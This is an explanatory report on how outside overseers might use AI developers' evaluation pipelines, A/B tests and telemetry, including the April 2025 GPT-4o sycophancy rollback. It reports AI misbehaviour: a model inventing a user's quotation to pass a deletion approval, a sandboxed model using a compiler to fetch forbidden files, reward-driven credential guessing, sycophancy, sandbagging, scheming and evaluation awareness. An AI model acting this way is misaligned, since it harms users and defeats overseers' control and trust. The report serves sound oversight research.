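# Using AI Developers' Own Testing Systems for External Safety Oversight

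## What developers test and record, and who outside might use it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them constantly, largely for their own purposes. They want to know whether a new version writes better code, whether customers prefer it and whether it will do something dangerous. A developer's experimentation infrastructure is the set of systems it uses to test changes and record the results. Outsiders who check a company's safety claims have mostly worked without access to these systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rest on public information and on products anyone can use. A regulator or an independent evaluator could in principle use the developer's own systems as well, and follow a model from training into daily use. The value and reliability of what they learned would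 depend on what those systems contain and who controls them.

The infrastructure has three parts. An evaluation pipeline automatically runs a model on set tasks, grades its answers and stores the scores. An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Telemetry is the data a system records in use, such as logs of conversations and AI agents' actions, and alerts from the software that monitors them.

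### One update, from training to release

Suppose a company wants to improve the model behind its chat assistant and coding agent. It trains a base model on example answers, then applies reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and run the evaluation pipeline on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of its September 2026 model, reports that the company did this throughout the model's later training. Anthropic's staff found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the model had started doing the same in other exercises. They dropped the faulty exercises from later training runs. Somebody testing only the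 finished model might have noticed the guessing but could hardly have traced it to those exercises.

Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first. Some developers now run a check before this step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's own review before internal use.

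When staff use a model, the developer can record how it behaves. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal traffic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. A company can also use these records in its tests. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

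OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of tests for a candidate update to ChatGPT: automated evaluations of skills and personality, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that can stop a launch, and then an A/B test on a small number of users. In the A/B test, OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the results look good, OpenAI widens the rollout while staff watch the incoming data, and they can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

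Outside testers, if there are any, have tended to come in late in this sequence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Afterwards the company would still have its scores, the A/B results and whichever checkpoints it chose to keep, but the conversations may not last. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days. A product profile titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the same period for the abuse-monitoring logs of OpenAI's developer interface, where eligible customers can arrange for no retention. An overseer who arrives three months after a release may therefore find the alerts but not the conversations that triggered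 them.

### Which question each part can answer

The three parts can give different results, as a failed launch in April 2025 showed. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those in the release process measured sycophancy. The A/B test had also looked good, because the users in it liked the model. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the behaviour was wrong. It began a full rollback on Monday.

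A company can use an evaluation pipeline to measure what a given checkpoint does on tasks that someone thought to include. The pipeline suits questions about capability and refusal, such as whether a checkpoint can help with a cyberattack and whether it will. Because the tasks stay fixed, the company can also compare checkpoints directly.

An A/B test measures the effects of an update. The company randomly chooses which users receive the new version, so if the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the update caused the difference. The test can show whether the update made users rate answers more highly or talk to the assistant for longer. The company will learn whether longer conversations are good for users only if it also measures something relevant to that question.

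Telemetry can reveal rare behaviours that tests are likely to miss. Anthropic gave 1 in 10,000 completions as the upper limit for most of Fable 5.1's workarounds. Its test for misuse of its coding agent consists of 1,220 runs, so the expected number of cases at that rate would be about 0.12 (1,220 × 0.0001), and the test would most likely miss the behaviour. Logs of real use are large enough to contain such cases, but it is hard to determine their cause from logs because there is no comparison group. Anthropic suspected that Fable 5.1 distorted users' wishes somewhat more often than earlier models when instructing its subagents, but added that changes in Anthropic's own safeguards and instructions might account for the difference.

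One warning about GPT-4o came from outside these three sources. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the measured results were good. An auditor who saw only the stored scores would have seen no problem with the launch, and would have needed to talk to the testers or read their notes to learn of their doubts.

### The people who might look

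Regulators are public authorities with legal powers over a company, including in some places the power to demand records of its tests. They may still need technical help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, provides such help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

Government testing institutes, of which the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have the technical staff to use developers' tests and records. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists its work with both institutes among its collaborations, which is a fair description because they see only what the company agrees to show them.

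Contracted evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, work under terms they negotiate with the developer. OpenAI's terms include a non-disclosure agreement and an offer of payment. The payment never depends on the results, and some evaluators decline it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what evaluators publish. Some of these arrangements became much closer in 2026. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR.

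Academic researchers are usually the freest to publish but have the least access. Most test the product on sale. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a released product can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave researchers with too few results to draw a statistically sound conclusion.

The categories overlap. METR receives free access and computing credit from companies, partners with the British institute, and advises the European regulator, so its findings can reach the public or a government by several routes.

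### Five degrees of use

At minimum, an outsider can read a developer's reports about its testing systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a reader can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot discover a test that the report leaves out. METR had slightly more material for an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received five passages missing from the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

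An outsider who can query the stored results can compare the report with the record. The nearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data, which affected the assessment. In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot follow the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

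Anthropic has tried a comparison of this kind on itself. It gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal chat channels and asked it to check the draft alignment chapter of the September system card. The model judged the chapter accurate but listed omissions, including two observations that staff had grouped with an incident the chapter did report. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two observations, and that it considered both less concerning than the published incident.

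Rerunning the developer's tests guards against a different problem, which is that a company may publish only its best run. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests, over 61 prompts tried ten times each. An evaluator with the same prompts and the same checkpoint could repeat all 610 runs. Chance would be unlikely to explain a difference of more than about three percentage points between the two results. Charnock and colleagues make stable access to one fixed version a condition for this sort of replication. Such replication is not routine. When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web (2026) observed that nobody outside OpenAI had yet reproduced the company's figures. Scale is one obstacle. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks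 but not to repeat the work, because few organisations other than the major AI companies could run experiments of that size. The assessors' advice did change the final procedure. Even an exact replication of Anthropic's test would not correct for badly chosen prompts, because it would reuse them.

That is why an overseer might commission new tests, which outsiders design and either run themselves or have the developer run. One of Anthropic's partners built an environment in which Fable 5.1 worked inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing space, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed what the outside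 evaluators caught. The partner did this without querying Anthropic's stored results, so an overseer does not have to go through the degrees in order.

The most an outsider could have is control, which means choosing the model version, the conditions and the timing as well as the tasks. The security company Gray Swan has partial control. It runs its own benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, and it selected the 1,804 attacks itself. But Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers switched on, and in some cases these pass a request to an older model. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs meant to test Fable 5.1. There is a security reason for the rule, and by Anthropic's figures the attacks succeeded at about the same low rate with the older model (0.06% of runs) as without it (0.07%). Even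 so, the rule meant that Anthropic, the company under test, determined which model answered in those runs.

### Realistic evidence in the developer's hands

The argument for using the developer's systems is that they hold the most realistic evidence available. Staged tests are losing some of their value because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Records of real work are less exposed to this problem, and they also cover periods that a test before release cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, long before there is a final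 checkpoint for outsiders to examine. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also be easier to detect in earlier checkpoints. According to Apollo Research, a scheming model escapes detection only if it both behaves covertly and obscures its reasoning. A partly trained model may fail at one of the two. Whether this happens in practice remains an open question, and the argument for testing during training depends heavily on it.

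But the developer built these systems, runs them and can alter them. It writes the tests, sets the threshold at which a monitor raises an alert, decides how long to keep logs and picks the versions that outsiders see. This control can cause problems even when the developer acts in good faith. For example, the evaluator Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some of its earlier results for Claude 5 models as "without thinking". The models had been reasoning before they answered because Anthropic had changed a default setting in its interface.

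An overseer can avoid much of this dependence by testing the public product instead, but loses the realism that made the internal systems attractive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rank logs, monitoring systems and code among the sources that allow the best assurance, but warn that access to them also increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take from the company on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

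## Randomised tests on live users

The A/B test is the one system a developer runs that measures how a change affects people. An overseer who wants to know whether an update made people more dependent on a chatbot has good reason to start there, if the company measured dependence.

Online companies have spent about two decades refining the method. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. No overseer could review all of those, so it helps to know what a single test involves and where it can go wrong.

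### From assignment to launch

To test a new version of its chat model, a company can put it behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that determines which users receive it. Software then assigns users at random, typically by running each account's ID through a function that turns it into an effectively random number. The same ID always produces the same number, so a user stays on the same version from day to day. With random assignment, two large groups will be nearly alike, even in traits nobody recorded, whereas people who volunteer for a new version may be keener or lonelier than people who don't.

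The company usually increases exposure in stages. In an example from the Uber paper *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), 1% of users get a new feature on the first day and another 1% are the control group. The share with the feature rises to 5%, 20% and 50% over the next three days, and everyone has it on the fifth. Software compares measures such as the crash rate throughout, and if one worsens, engineers can switch the feature off for everyone. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) treats the stages before 50% as a way to limit risk and the 50% stage as the one that gives the most accurate estimate.

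Someone also has to choose the outcome measures. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that a test may produce hundreds or even thousands of them, many of which engineers use only for debugging. A few make up the "overall evaluation criterion", which the company is trying to improve, and others are guardrails, which it is trying not to worsen. This sorting matters for safety because a measure of users' distress could hold up a launch if the company made it a guardrail, but probably not if it were one of several hundred debugging figures.

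Analysts subtract the control group's average from the new version's average, then calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. By convention, they call a result significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. If an update changes nothing and the company tracks 200 measures, about ten will still look significant by luck. An outsider who searches all the measures for signs of harm will therefore find some even when the update has no effect, and a company will find apparent benefits in the same way.

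Stopping a test early can also produce false results. Larsen and colleagues describe "peeking", in which staff watch the figures as they arrive and stop the test as soon as one becomes significant. This greatly increases the rate of false positives unless the company uses a sequential test, whose thresholds allow for repeated looks. An auditor would want to see the original test plan, including its main measure and stopping date, as well as the result.

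Finally, people decide whether to launch. The workshop experts agreed that the estimated effects are only one of several inputs, so a record of the test does not fully explain the decision.

### Checking the size of the groups

Comparing the sizes of a test's two groups takes little effort and needs no private data. If the company planned an even split, the groups should be almost equal in size. A gap larger than chance would explain is called a sample ratio mismatch, and *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost telemetry among the causes.

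Suppose a test planned to split a million users evenly but recorded 501,500 in one group and 498,500 in the other. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which squares each group's deviation from its planned size, divides by that planned size and adds the results. Each group contributes 1,500²/500,000, or 4.5, for a total of 9. A total of 9 or more would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, so something has probably gone wrong, even though the groups differ by just 0.6%.

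The mismatch matters because the missing users are unlikely to be typical. If a new version froze during very long conversations, before the app had sent its records, the heaviest users would be missing from that version's results, and it might look safer than it was. eBay automatically checks for this mismatch, according to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022). A regulator could do the same for every test a company ran, using only the planned ratio and the number of users recorded in each group.

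### Keeping some users back

Tests typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. To learn about slower effects, a company can launch a change but withhold it from a small random group, called a holdout. Statsig, which sells testing software, suggests in its guide *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022) keeping a feature from 1% of users and comparing them with the other 99% after several months.

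In a holdout test, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the quality filters that push down material such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, which on its own would have suggested that the filters were bad for business. But after two years, they were less active than everyone else.

The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and there is decent evidence for this. In 200 Netflix tests, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. But this evidence mostly concerns commercial measures, and two months is a short time for a habit or a delusion to develop. Sigerson and colleagues also concede that systematic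 evidence is scarce, partly because companies stop bad tests early and choose which ones to continue. The exceptions they list include changes to the quality of content, with clickbait as the main example. Flattery from a chatbot seems closer to clickbait than to most of what Netflix tests, so the low overall rate of reversals may not apply to it.

Holdouts also have practical problems. Bing once tried to measure the lasting effects of showing more advertisements, but many of the people who disliked them had left, leaving a biased sample. Chatbots pose a further problem because they keep changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. A holdout lasting that year would have measured the combined effect of all five updates, and would have required the company to keep serving the original model.

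### How many users a test needs

The strongest argument for using a company's own tests is arithmetical. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome and d is the smallest difference the test should detect. The two z values depend on how much error the analyst will accept. With a 5% significance threshold and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d), they are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.8, and doubling it gives roughly 16. For an outcome that either happens to a user or doesn't, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share of users affected. So:

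n = 16p(1−p)/d²

If a harm affects 0.15% of users and an update raises the rate by a tenth, to 0.165%, then p is 0.0015, d is 0.00015, and n is about 1.07 million users in each group. The starting rate is realistic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be 1.2 million people, and a rise of a tenth would add 120,000.

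Few outsiders could recruit 2.1 million people for a study. For OpenAI, they would have been less than 0.3% of its weekly users.

An outsider could run a less sensitive test, though it would be expensive. Because the required number of people falls with the square of the difference, detecting a doubling of the same harm would take only about 16,000 people per group (taking p as the average of the two rates). Independent studies can therefore detect large changes in rare harms, but moderate changes, which could still affect a great many people, can be detected only in the company's data.

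Even 1.07 million is optimistic, because it assumes the company can identify every affected user without error. Suppose an automated classifier reads the conversations and catches every real case, but wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users. False alarms would then outnumber real cases by more than six to one, and the test would need over 8 million users per group. An auditor who relied on such a test would have to examine the classifier as closely as the experiment.

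### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a misleading A/B test. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone, but OpenAI later judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

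Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. The engineers then tried those versions on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

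The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, saying that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, experienced staff had doubts and the company knew about them.

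OpenAI launched HH anyway, and has since called this the wrong decision. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and users soon complained. When one jokingly pitched a soggy cereal cafe, ChatGPT replied with encouragement. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

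OpenAI told users that the restored version was more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an earlier one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would hold back a popular model because its testers were uneasy.

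### Reading the same dashboard

Could an outsider with access to the same test results have stopped the launch? Probably not from the headline figures, which all favoured HH.

A careful outsider might still have noticed a problem with the design, but would have needed a description of the reward signals alongside the test results. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures in its A/B tests. Good ratings therefore showed mainly that the training had worked, and were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

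The same reader could have asked which known failures had no measure at all. Sycophancy was already a known failure, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

With permission to run new analyses on the conversations, the outsider could have learned much more. Sycophancy was common, so a small sample would have been enough to detect a change. For example, detecting a hypothetical rise from 10% to 15% in the share of conversations with excessive flattery would have taken about 700 conversations from each group. Because OpenAI had already assigned users at random, the outsider could have attributed the difference to the update.

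Such an analysis would still have understated the problem. An A/B test measures only the difference from the control version, which here was presumably GG, the default at the time. If GG was already sycophantic, the test would have shown how much worse HH was, but not how sycophantic either version was.

OpenAI has since invested heavily in this kind of testing. In September 2025 it announced the purchase of Statsig, whose software for A/B tests and feature flags it already used. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* puts the price at $1.1 billion. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) credits the software with a "central role" in how the company ships products. Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, including the systems that OpenAI groups under "Integrity". In May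 2026 the analytics company Amplitude agreed to take over Statsig's brand and customers, while OpenAI kept the team. The purchase has a drawback for an overseer, because the people who best understand the software behind OpenAI's tests now work for OpenAI instead of an independent supplier.

The pressure to increase usage has also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because the product is useful, which may well be true for most users, but the rate at which users returned was also one of the measures on which HH had done better.

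### Harms outside the test

The clearest gap in these tests is that they miss any outcome the company doesn't measure. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. Its A/B tests, however large, therefore could not have compared rates of distress between versions. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. A randomised comparison could have helped to answer that if OpenAI had been looking for distress. The company has since started to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm, so data for such a comparison now exist.

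Some harms also develop too slowly for a two-week test to detect. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study of 981 people, and separately surveyed more than 4,000 users. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but warns that this is a correlation. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Even so, the finding makes ordinary A/B tests harder to interpret, because they usually count an increase in daily use as a good result. The study was also far too small to detect rare harms. At a rate of 0.15%, one would expect only one or two affected people among the 981.

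Effects that spread between users cause a different kind of error, because A/B tests normally assume that one person's version does not affect another person's outcome. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a new messaging feature on LinkedIn. People who have the feature send more messages and their friends in the control group reply, so activity rises in both groups and the test underestimates the feature's effect. With AI systems, the person affected may not be in the test. If an update made a model better at writing fraudulent emails, the victims would be the people who received them, and the fraudster's satisfaction ratings would probably go up. A company can capture some of the spread by assigning whole regions or organisations to one version, but it then has far fewer independent units to compare.

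A/B tests can miss very rare disasters, even with many users. If a test of n users records no cases of an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test of a million users with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of three per million, or 2,400 people among 800 million. If the event were a user getting working help with a biological weapon, a single case could be a catastrophe, so no one should estimate the rate by waiting for cases. That risk has to be assessed before release, as well as evaluations allow.

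### Experiments on people who did not agree to them

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that platforms do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Few people mind this when a test changes the colour of a button, but it becomes a serious objection when the company suspects that one version may hurt users.

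The standard example is a Facebook experiment from January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports how researchers altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for one week. The software left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words for one group of users, and some of those that contained negative words for another. Each group had a control group that lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Among users who were shown fewer positive posts, the proportion of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the proportion of negative words rose by 0.04. These effects were tiny, and word counts are an indirect measure of mood.

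The objection was that the researchers had set out to learn whether they could shift people's emotions and had relied on Facebook's general data policy for consent. This objection applied however small the effect was. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, noted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research. But he was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

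Defenders of experiments reply that the alternative is often worse, because a company that doesn't test a change will usually impose it on everyone. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes research by Meyer and colleagues, who asked people about cases such as a hospital director who wants to remind doctors of safety rules. The director could print the rules on badges, print them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and compare infections. In nearly every case, people rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either policy untested.

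Researchers dispute whether people are this averse to experiments. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) corrected what they saw as a statistical error in the original work, and the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. A later replication project by Mazar and colleagues concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answered that the project's one direct replication had reproduced the aversion perfectly. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people object to a test about as much as they object to the worst thing it does to anyone, which is quite reasonable. A regulator would then have little room to commission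 a test of a chatbot it believed to be harmful.

An overseer can avoid much of this problem by studying tests that the company is running anyway. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B test exposed a small number of users to HH before the launch exposed everybody. An outsider who analysed that test would have put nobody else at risk, and might have kept the update from reaching several hundred million people. The remaining ethical problem is privacy, because a person or software has to read the conversations.

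With this approach, the overseer can study only what the company has chosen to test. Outsiders can help design new experiments, as academics did with Meta around the 2020 US election, and a regulator may be able to order them, but whoever adds a test shares responsibility for what happens to the people in it. That responsibility is smallest when the new version is expected to be safer. For example, ChatGPT now encourages users to take breaks during long sessions. If a company releases a safeguard like this to randomly chosen groups in stages, the users still waiting form a control group and simply keep the version they already had. A wait of a few weeks seems easy to justify. Facebook's holdout left people without some of its quality filters for two years, which would be much harder to defend if the filters were protecting them from serious harm.

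## Safety evaluation pipelines

To assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, a company has to rely on its evaluation pipeline. The resulting score depends on both the model and decisions that staff made along the way, most of which could reasonably have been different.

### From checkpoint to verdict

A developer testing whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks must first choose which checkpoint to test. Training often continues until shortly before release, so a copy that testers get early enough to study properly may differ substantially from the one customers receive. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* describes an experiment in which Apollo Research tested several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences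 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. The developer must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could obtain, while testing the helpful-only version shows what an attacker could obtain if the safeguards failed.

The next component is the set of tasks, which can be public or private. Public tasks let the developer compare its model with others, but the answers may have leaked into the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Private tasks reduce this problem, but outsiders can't judge their quality.

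The developer also decides which tools the model may use during testing. It could test the model alone, which is cheap and easy to repeat, or add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run code, search the web and retry failed steps. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can significantly change the same model's performance. Testing without a scaffold may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

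Even with good tools, a model may score badly because testers put too little effort into elicitation (drawing out its full ability). It may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested ways to recover the hidden abilities of sandbagging models. Better prompts did not work reliably, but training on a single correct example consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Still, a developer that relied on prompts might have badly misjudged what a model could do.

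A grader, often another AI model, then assesses the answers. The wording of its instructions can greatly affect the results. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two sets of test tasks and asked whether they came from tests or from real use. GPT-5.4 classed more than 89% of the transcripts as tests when the question was about their origin, but 5% or less of the same transcripts when it was about the likely motivation behind them.

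Aggregation, the step that combines many grades into one score, can hide just as much. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding prompts, ten times each, and the model complied in 59 of the 610 runs. Those 59 runs could have come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59. An attacker who can try each prompt ten times would succeed with about 10% of the prompts in the first case and 97% in the second, although the average compliance rate is the same.

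Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 20% and the model solves 8 of 50 tasks, it scores 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 29%. The model passes if the developer compares the score with the threshold, but not if the developer uses the top of the interval instead. Either rule is defensible if the developer chose it before seeing the result.

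### The rule of three

Some of the most reassuring results are those with no failures at all. The 3/n limit for A/B tests with no recorded cases applies to them too, and it follows from a short calculation. If a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

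(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer that sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

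The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 300 prompts run ten times each. If the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials would, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100. The limit also doubles if the grader misses half of all failures. The calculation applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a clean record in short conversations provides little evidence about an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

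### Repeating, altering and replacing the tests

Rerunning the developer's tests shows whether the reported score is right, but an outsider can learn more by changing one stage at a time. For example, they could reword the prompts, improve the scaffold, use a different grader or switch off the safety filters. The change in score shows how much the developer's original choice at that stage matters, and if the change is large, any safety claim based on the score also depends on that choice. These tests require the developer's tasks, code and grading instructions as well as the model, so an outsider with only the public product can't run them.

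New tests can reveal problems that the developer did not think to look for, but they take time to build. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or even rerun tests that failed. New tests also depend on their designers' choices. An outsider who knows the model less well than its developer may elicit less from it, so a low score may reflect the outsider's inexperience. It therefore seems best to start with the developer's own pipeline, check how sensitive the results are, and spend the remaining time on whatever the developer left out.

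### The case for more than queries

How much an outsider can find out also depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor tries the ones that seem relevant and may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

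White-box auditors can examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). With these, they can construct stronger attacks or look for signs of deception. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to reveal dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results, which would help auditors trace a problem to its source.

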